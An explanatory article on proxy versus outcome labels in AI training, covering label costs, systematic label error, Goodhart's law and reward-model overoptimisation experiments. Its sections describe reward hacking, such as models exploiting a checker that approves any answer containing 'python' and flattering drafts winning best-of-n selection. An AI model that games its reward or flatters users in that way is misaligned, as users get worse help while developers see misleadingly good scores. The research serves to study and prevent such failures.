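# Choosing between cheap proxy labels and costly outcome labels for training AI systems

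## What proxy labels and outcome labels are, and what each costs

Most machine learning depends on labels, which record the right answer for an example or grade an output. A spam filter learns from messages that people marked as spam. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text from large unlabelled archives, and its developers then use labels to train it to give the answers they want. The result a developer cares about is often slow or expensive to observe, whereas a click or a star rating arrives at once and costs almost nothing. Developers must therefore often choose between a label that records that result and one that is easy to get.

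The target is the result the developer wants, stated before anyone chooses a label. A proxy label stands in for the target and is cheap and quick to collect. An outcome label records whether the target result occurred, usually at a higher cost and after a delay. Google's *Datasets*, a teaching page for developers, makes a similar distinction. For a model that predicts who owns a bicycle, a data column headed "bicycle owner" is a direct label, and a subscription to a cycling magazine is a proxy. In most real cases, the data has no direct label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write the target as Y* and the observed label as Y. For example, Y* might be a patient's medical need and Y the cost of the patient's care, or Y* might be a worker's performance and Y the supervisor's review. Predicting Y accurately does not by itself show that Y measures Y*. Their paper is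 about models that predict risks for human decision-makers, but the point holds for chatbots too.

Suppose an electronics company runs a chatbot that answers customers' technical questions. The target is a lasting fix for the customer's problem. The proxy label is an immediate thumbs-up from the customer. The outcome label is whether the problem is still solved after 30 days, which the company learns from its repair tickets and by writing to the customer. If the chatbot advises a restart and the printer works, the customer may press thumbs-up. If the printer fails again a week later, the thumbs-up stays in the data as a success. A reply that first asked about the cable might have led to a lasting repair but earned no thumbs-up.

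Whether a label is a proxy or an outcome depends on what it is compared with. A model judge (a language model that grades outputs) is a proxy for a human rater. A rater who reads a program is a proxy for a test that runs it, and the test is a proxy for how the program behaves in use. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) applies the word "proxy" even to rewards often considered exact, because checks on mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps and unit tests have limited coverage. Even comparing a final answer with an answer key can produce errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

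Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured several links of such a chain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They studied a tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built into its patient records. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of likely errors. The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Clinicians with the tool made 22% fewer treatment errors when the model GPT-4.1 graded the visits, and 13% fewer when the graders were physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool. When the clinics phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and makes both the tool's model and the grader, which is some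 reason to prefer the physicians' figure.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported a later randomised trial of nearly the same tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts rated the notes clearly better when clinicians had the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval includes both a modest benefit and no effect, so the trial does not show that better notes were useless to patients. An evaluator who saw only the notes would have reported a clear success, although the trial did not establish whether the tool reduced treatment failure.

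### Cost, delay, coverage and fidelity

Labels differ in price, delay, the share of cases they cover, and fidelity, meaning how closely they follow the target. Prices are the easiest to find. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical chatbots, models graded answers against written criteria. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid for labels from both crowd workers and a commercial model, which marked German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The human labels in *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) mark whether a passage is relevant to a query, and those in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) mark whether "they" means one person or several. Physicians compared pairs of medical answers for *ProMedical* (2026), and 51 lawyers judged legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026).

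| Label | Price of one | Time for one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judgement, medical answer | $0.0009 (second grader) | half a second (main grader) | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Model label, comment | $0.001 | – | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowd label, comment | $0.083 | – | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Human label, relevance | $0.10 | 30 seconds | *Completing Missing Annotation* |
| Crowd label, pronoun | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable | 36 to 72 seconds | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
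| Physician's review, pair of answers | $4 | 30 minutes | *ProMedical* |
| Lawyer's judgement | about $16 | – | *JudgmentBench* |
| Patient's own report | a phone call | 8 days | Korom and colleagues |
| Treatment failure | two phone calls; two physicians per reported event | 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues |

The pronoun labels more than doubled in price because the project had to pay workers whose answers it then threw out. Expert prices mostly reflect wages. *ProMedical* paid its physicians about $8 an hour, while *JudgmentBench* assumes $1,000 an hour for a law firm's time. Models are not always much cheaper than people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts a label from a small self-hosted model at no more than $0.0025 but one from a top commercial model at about $0.36, while three crowd workers together cost £0.41 per example. A model judge's price also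 leaves out the cost of writing its marking scheme. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a clinician needed 17.7 minutes to write the criteria for one case, which comes to about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a model wrote a set for two cents.

An outcome can be expensive to measure because it is rare. In the Kenyan trial, researchers had to follow about 48 patients for every treatment failure they recorded. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in them would require more than 100,000 patients.

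Cost and delay often rise together, but they are separate properties. *Future-as-Label* (2026), from the company Lightning Rod Labs, trains forecasting models on events such as elections and court decisions. These labels are slow to arrive but nearly free, because the results become public without any paid annotator. Expert review is expensive but can be quick, since one review takes minutes. Experts are scarce, though, and the 20 clinicians who wrote criteria for *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* needed five months to supply 919 hours of work.

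A model judge has a clear advantage in coverage because it can grade every case. Physicians rated 5,666 of the Kenyan visits, about one in seven, and the follow-up calls reached about 38.5% of patients. The rated visits were a random sample, so leaving out the rest mainly reduces precision. The patients who answered the phone, however, may differ from those who did not. User reactions are even rarer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, the "Love" reaction. A cheap label can therefore be missing from nearly every case, and the few users who leave one are self-selected. Outcome labels are also incomplete, because the support company sees the 30-day result only for the reply it sent.

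Fidelity is harder to measure because doing so requires some record of the target. People usually report how often a label agrees with the next one up the chain. An expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments for Hakimi and colleagues agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them. Han and colleagues compared reactions with later behaviour. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, and the same rise in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds. These correlations are rather weak, and staying active is itself only a proxy for being well served.

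### How training uses a label

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. The simplest way to train it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. The support company, for example, could fine-tune its assistant on past replies that earned a thumbs-up. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned a model first on error-prone labels from a much smaller model and then on correct ones. Their label prices of $0.10 and $1 are units assumed for the experiment, whereas the price gap between a model judge and a physician in the table is more than four-thousandfold.

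A reward model is a model trained on labels to score outputs, so that a policy can train on the scores. Developers commonly fit it to comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice, answers with scores s₁ and s₂ give

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that the rater picks the higher-scored answer 88% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Han and colleagues fitted their reward model for helpfulness this way. Hearts are given to single responses rather than pairs, so for these they trained a classifier to predict the probability that a response receives one. Either kind of reward model can score text that no person has read, so a small set of labels can be used to score every case,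 but the model adds another step between the score and the target.

In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. Many current methods sample several outputs for the same prompt and compare them with each other. The advantage of output i is how much better it scored than its group, which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write as

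Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let the support assistant draft four replies to one question, and let one earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful draft has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Gupta and Joshi note, the group contributes nothing to learning. The customer sees only one draft, so the company would need a reward model to score the other three.

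Developers also limit how far training may move the policy from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives to output y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. Suppose 10% of the assistant's replies ended with a warm goodbye before training and 50% do afterwards, with nothing else changed. The divergence is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 in natural logarithms. A developer can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward as a penalty, or set a ceiling on it, a KL budget. The number gives the size of a change and not its merit, and better diagnoses could produce the same 0.51 as goodbyes.

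### Random noise and systematic error

Any type of label is sometimes wrong, and the pattern of the errors usually matters more for training than their number. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true reward, it doesn't depend on the question or the output. For example, a customer's finger might slip while they are rating an answer. A systematic error does depend on the question or the output, as when customers reward a friendly tone whether or not the advice was right.

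Random noise in labels tends to average out. If a label wrongly approves bad outputs at rate p and wrongly rejects good ones at rate q, bad outputs score p on average and good ones score 1 − q, a difference of 1 − p − q. With both rates at 20%, the difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect label. Comparisons within a group therefore still favour good outputs on average, but more weakly. If the difference is zero, the labels provide nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training pushes the policy towards bad outputs.

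Egashira and colleagues tested the distinction on sums of decimal numbers, using a perfect checker that they could deliberately damage. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the model's final performance. When the checker instead approved any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with made-up results, and only 0.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6% with the undamaged checker. Another systematic error did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in one particular format, the model stopped using that format and then learned to add almost as well as it had with the undamaged checker. The model learned the pattern in the checker's errors in both cases, but it could exploit the pattern only when the checker approved wrong answers.

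These were small models on a toy task, and even random errors average out only up to a point. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies. In one experiment they cite, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after the experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although the calculation above predicts only slower learning.

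The errors in thumbs-up data are largely systematic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chat models in live use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that comes later. They also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up came to favour long answers over clarifying questions, so the developers stopped using its scores as a direct reward and kept them only as one aid in ranking candidate replies. Guerdan and colleagues describe a label's reliability as roughly a matter of variance and its validity as a matter of bias. Collecting more labels reduces only the variance. Ten times as many thumbs-ups would average out customers' accidental clicks, but a support assistant would still be rewarded more for a warm goodbye than for a clarifying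 question.

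## Why a system trained on a proxy can miss its target

Labels with random errors and labels with systematic errors can agree with the target equally often and still produce systems that behave differently. Best-of-n sampling shows why with little mathematics. The support company's assistant drafts n replies to a question, a proxy scores them, and the customer receives the highest-scoring draft. No parameters change, but the procedure favours high proxy scores just as training does, and more strongly as n grows.

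### Random error shrinks the gain

Let P be a draft's proxy score and T its value on the target, both in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

T = rP + √(1 − r²) E,

where E is noise that has nothing to do with P. Choosing a draft for its P therefore leaves E at zero on average. Write mₙ for the average value of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen draft scores mₙ on the proxy and r·mₙ on the target.

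With 100 drafts, mₙ is about 2.5, so at r = 0.5 the proxy rises by 2.5 standard deviations and the target by 1.25. With 1,000 drafts, the figures are 3.24 and 1.62. A correlation of 0.5 arises when the score equals the target value plus independent noise with three times the target's variance, and even that much noise only halves the benefit. The company's replies improve less than their scores do, but selecting harder never makes them worse.

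### A rare feature can reverse it

Now suppose that 1% of drafts flatter the customer, for instance by agreeing with a wrong guess about the fault. Flattery adds 4 to the proxy score and takes 2 from the target value, and everything else stays as before. Let q be the probability that the chosen draft flatters and M its average proxy score. Without the flattery bonus that score would average M − 4q, so the chosen draft's target value is

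0.5(M − 4q) − 2q = 0.5M − 4q.

Numerical integration gives M and q for each n. The gains below are measured against a single random draft.

| Drafts | Proxy gain | Chosen draft flatters | Target gain | Target gain if no draft flatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | 9% | +0.53 | +0.77 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 60% | −0.56 | +1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.47 | 99.9% | −1.22 | +1.62 |

Ten drafts usually include no flattering one, but 100 drafts include at least one in 63% of cases. A flattering draft nearly always wins when there is one, because its bonus of 4 exceeds what the best honest draft usually scores. The target gain peaks at around ten drafts and falls to zero at around 50, while the proxy gain keeps growing. The loss is largest, at about 1.4, near 500 drafts. After that, almost every winner is a flattering draft, so extra drafts only help to find better flattering drafts, and the company would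 need more than a million drafts to bring the target gain back to zero.

A company that checked its proxy against the target on a random sample of drafts could easily miss this. The correlation between the two across all drafts, including flattering ones, is still 0.38, so the company would probably conclude that its proxy was mediocre but usable. That is true at n = 10 but false at n = 100. The sizes of the bonus and the penalty are invented for this example, but flattery has also caused trouble in deployed chatbots.

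### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known later wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The "target" here is the proxy that people optimise, not the result they want. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two of them in terms close to the calculations above.

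Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever proxy and target correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. When proxy and target are jointly normal, the correction is to multiply every score by their correlation, r. This removes the bias from the forecast but does not change which option scores highest.

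In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score picks cases outside the range where the proxy and the target were correlated. Flattery fits this description best. About one in 300,000 drafts with an average proxy score is flattering, but among drafts that score 4, the flattering ones outnumber the rest by thirty to one.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and target are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers with a reward model trained to give longer answers higher scores would produce longer answers that are no better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes adversarial Goodhart as involving someone who tries to game the proxy. Nobody does so in the flattery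 example, where the drafts are random and selection alone causes the harm.

### Errors with heavy tails

The size of a proxy's rare errors can matter more than their number. A distribution, such as that of financial returns, has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the target value and X is the error, and examines whether limiting the KL divergence from the starting model makes such a proxy safe to train on.

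When the error is heavy-tailed, keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy small does not limit the proxy score. To illustrate the proof, suppose the error exceeds any t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A policy could make errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15, compared with 0.51 for the assistant's new habit of saying goodbye. Another policy could achieve the same gain with a divergence of 0.0024 by making errors above 100,000 occur 0.01% of the time. The divergence can shrink towards zero while the proxy score grows without limit, and the target value need not improve at all. This result does not require the error and target to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them.

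When the error is light-tailed, any fixed KL budget also limits how far the error can inflate the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the target value V, and V is light-tailed with no upper limit, then the best policy's V grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The result requires independence as well as light tails. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except where V lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. At each value of V, the error averages zero and has a light tail. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive noise, because a noise term of 10 is far more likely than a V of 10. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average V back to zero.

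Flattery also violates independence, because it raises the score and lowers the target. The target gain does eventually grow without bound, as in the reassuring limit, but only after millions of drafts, so a theorem about the limit is little help in predicting what happens at n = 100.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tests two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found text with higher scores, but this text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search could not cover every possible text, and two models are a small sample. Still, if errors in reward models usually have light tails, something other than heavy tails must explain the over-optimisation measured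 in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is probably dependence between error and target.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result in the same additive model, where the effect depends on how the error is distributed. Normally distributed error produces only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the highest-scoring cases, so a higher score there is evidence of a worse result.

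### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no random error can still cause harm because it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about, and the proxy covers only some of them. In this model, more of any attribute is better, each attribute has a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.

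Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so optimisation would not have settled.

One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and with diversity and well-being at 6. If it then maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. This raises the proxy from 6 to 14.1 but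 lowers utility from 18 to 14.1. The highest possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5.

The second theorem assumes compactness, which here means roughly that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or very bad. Under that condition, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers utility without limit, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

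In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world began at (3, 3) but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it began at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot determine whether maximising the proxy does harm. The condition also excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

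Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both parts hold, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Otherwise, maximising it may be harmless. For example, if utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, putting everything into y maximises both the proxy and utility.

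This framing also lets us calculate the loss from a bad proxy. In the happiness example, the best feasible utility is about 6.64 and optimising the proxy yields 4.25, so measuring and maximising true utility is worth up to about 2.4 units. The model doesn't show how soon harm begins, since its results concern the end of optimisation, and the basic version includes no uncertainty or opponents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the proxy cover the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource at each step, and that the developer revise it before the system has moved far. Small steps then improve utility, as long as the system does not waste resources. Neth objects that a developer who could rank every attribute in every state would hardly need a proxy. He prefers that the developer stop when results start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing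 only whether the target is improving or getting worse, which even a small number of outcome labels might reveal.

### The narrow conditions for a proxy that cannot mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward, however hard a developer optimises it.

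One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner, so leaving out the kitchen is safe.

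The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The first scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9), but the second scores higher on the true reward (1.9 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, by contrast, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. The result for randomised policies is the relevant one for language models, because they sample their words at random.

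The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The strict definition of hackability is a more important limitation. It counts a pair of policies as a failure even if training would never reach either, and it treats overlooking a good policy the same as favouring a bad one. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They conclude that safety requires limiting the policies or the amount of optimisation, since almost no proxy is safe by itself.

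*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than that base policy. By this test, choosing the best of 100 drafts in the flattery example is reward hacking, but choosing the best of ten is not, even though flattery already removes about a third of the possible gain. Developers can sometimes meet this weaker standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy prevents hacking by this definition.

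### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

Developers often reward progress towards a goal because the goal itself is rarely reached. This can produce a system that does worse than one that works the way people do. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, shows this with a three-state example. A common state earns 0, an intermediate state earns −1, and the goal earns a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the common state and takes a long time to reach the intermediate state again.

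Suppose M is 20 and the wait in the common state averages 100 moves. A system that always proceeds to the goal receives 19 every 102 moves, or about 0.19 per move. Suppose also that the proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate step, where it gives a reward of 1 because the step leads toward the goal. On this proxy, proceeding to the goal averages about 0.21 per move, but staying on the step forever averages 1. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per move, the lowest possible.

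In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove the general version of this result, but only for the three-state example. Their proxy is a blend of reward and value, where a state's value reflects the future reward it leads to. However small the share of value in the blend, a large enough M and a long enough wait produce the worst outcome. They expect similar trouble wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but promising state is easy to stay in, though they leave a general theorem for later work.

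Ordinary preference data can create the mistake without any decision by the developer. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but the usual fitting method assumes that their preference reflects only what happened within the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that if people who judge this way make unlimited comparisons of single moves, the fitted reward equals the value function up to a constant. Van Roy describes a system trained on human comparisons to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Similarly, if raters reward a support assistant's clarifying questions because they lead to repairs, the assistant might learn to keep asking them.

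### Errors that help training

In all of these results, a departure from the true reward is a possible source of harm. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that some departures speed up learning, because of how policy-gradient training, the common form of reinforcement learning for language models, updates the policy. In the simplest version of the theory, the push on each output is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The probability of a mediocre but common output can therefore grow much faster than that of an excellent but rare one.

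A policy might start with a 0.1% chance of producing an excellent output (reward 1), a 20% chance of a mediocre one (reward 0.8) and a 79.9% chance of a bad one (reward −1). The average reward is then about −0.64, so the excellent output has a larger advantage than the mediocre one (1.64 against 1.44). But training weights each advantage by the output's probability, so it reinforces the mediocre output about 176 times as strongly. The policy comes to favor the mediocre output, the excellent one becomes rarer, and learning stalls. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 avoids this delay. According to the theorem, the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

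The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, a simple softmax policy in which outputs share no features, and a proxy that is correct about everything else. The effect also appears in some real training runs. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to follow two instructions, one harder than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it to follow only the easier one, while giving credit only when it followed both could teach it both. In other cases, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

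The same paper finds that some errors hardly matter. An output whose wrong score is still below average gains little probability, and errors on very improbable outputs have little effect. The second finding may not cover even rare flattery, because the bound behind it tightens exponentially with training time. For one unit of training time, outputs with features of length 1, and a reward error of 2, keeping the policy within 0.1 of the correctly trained one (in total variation distance) requires the faulty outputs to start with a combined probability below about five in a million, far less than if 1% of drafts contained flattery.

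Whether an error is harmful therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the proxy. Reward models are usually tested by ranking accuracy, which measures how often they score the better answer higher. The paper introduces a version of this measure that ignores errors that are harmless according to its theory. Across 13 reward models, the new version was usually a better predictor of the gain from training than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments, so a developer cannot yet rely on such a score to choose a reward model without training on it and measuring the result.

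## How far a language model can be optimised against a proxy

The best number of drafts in the flattery example, about ten, comes from invented numbers. To find the peak for a real language model, researchers must measure the target repeatedly as optimisation gets stronger. This is expensive with human labels because the differences are small, so each measurement needs many labels. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human with a large reward model, whose score is called the gold reward. Later studies have copied the design.

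### The gold-reward experiment

The experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers choose a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters.
2. A policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and in each pair the answer with the higher gold score counts as the winner. They made 100,000 such comparisons.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from the comparisons without access to the gold scores. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
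4. The researchers optimise a policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.
5. At each stage they record both scores and plot them against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of drafts, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 5.9 for 1,000 drafts and 10 for 60,000.

As the divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two curves:

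R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times. If best-of-n selection did best with 20 drafts, its pick from 9,000 would still be slightly better than a random draft, a far gentler decline than in the flattery example. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000.

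Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

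Two findings complicate the use of a KL budget. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same gold curve without raising the curve, so it worked like ending training early, though the researchers suspect that other training settings could change this. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. Part of a policy's divergence can come from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as a new way of saying goodbye. A budget that suits one method may therefore be much too tight or too loose for another.

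### How the budget grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are admissible answers to any given prompt. A policy that has M comparisons and a KL budget of K can then gain at most

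σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting policy.

One term in the minimum comes from the limit on KL divergence. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a limit of K allows a shift of at most √(2K). The other term comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above the mean.

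A developer can nearly achieve the bound. With M comparisons, they can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, rank the responses, and pick the best admissible one. When data is the limit, this method reaches at least about 70% of the bound once M is large enough, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. The same holds if the labels contain random Bradley-Terry errors, although the method then needs more comparisons.

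The bound grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response is admissible (p = 1) and K is not the limit, it rises from 3.90σ for 1,000 comparisons to 5.39σ for 1,000,000, an increase of about 38%. If 1% of responses are admissible, the bound is 2.47σ for 1,000 comparisons and rises by 80% over the same range.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used 8,192 drafts for each of 128 new prompts to find the number of drafts at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that number, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) line explained 97.0% to 99.2% across all three proxies, and 94.7% to 96.3% for the two smaller ones when the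 experimenters added random errors that changed a third of the labels.

These fits support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. A line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels, though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. Because the researchers picked the best number of drafts for each dataset, they tested only the half of the formula that concerns M. They also trained no policy and used no human labels.

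The formula implies that developers should set K close to log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, so the number of drafts, n, can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But p is a stylised quantity that developers can't look up, so the rule is better for adjusting a value of K that already works than for choosing the first one.

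The theory also leaves out the decline in gold reward. The bound becomes flat past K = log(pM), and further optimisation neither helps nor hurts if the proxy is ideal, meaning that it scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. Real proxies are not ideal, so further optimisation can lower the gold reward. The theory also assumes that the M labels are right on average, and collecting more labels does not remove a systematic error such as customers' taste for flattery.

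### More accurate judges can be worse to train on

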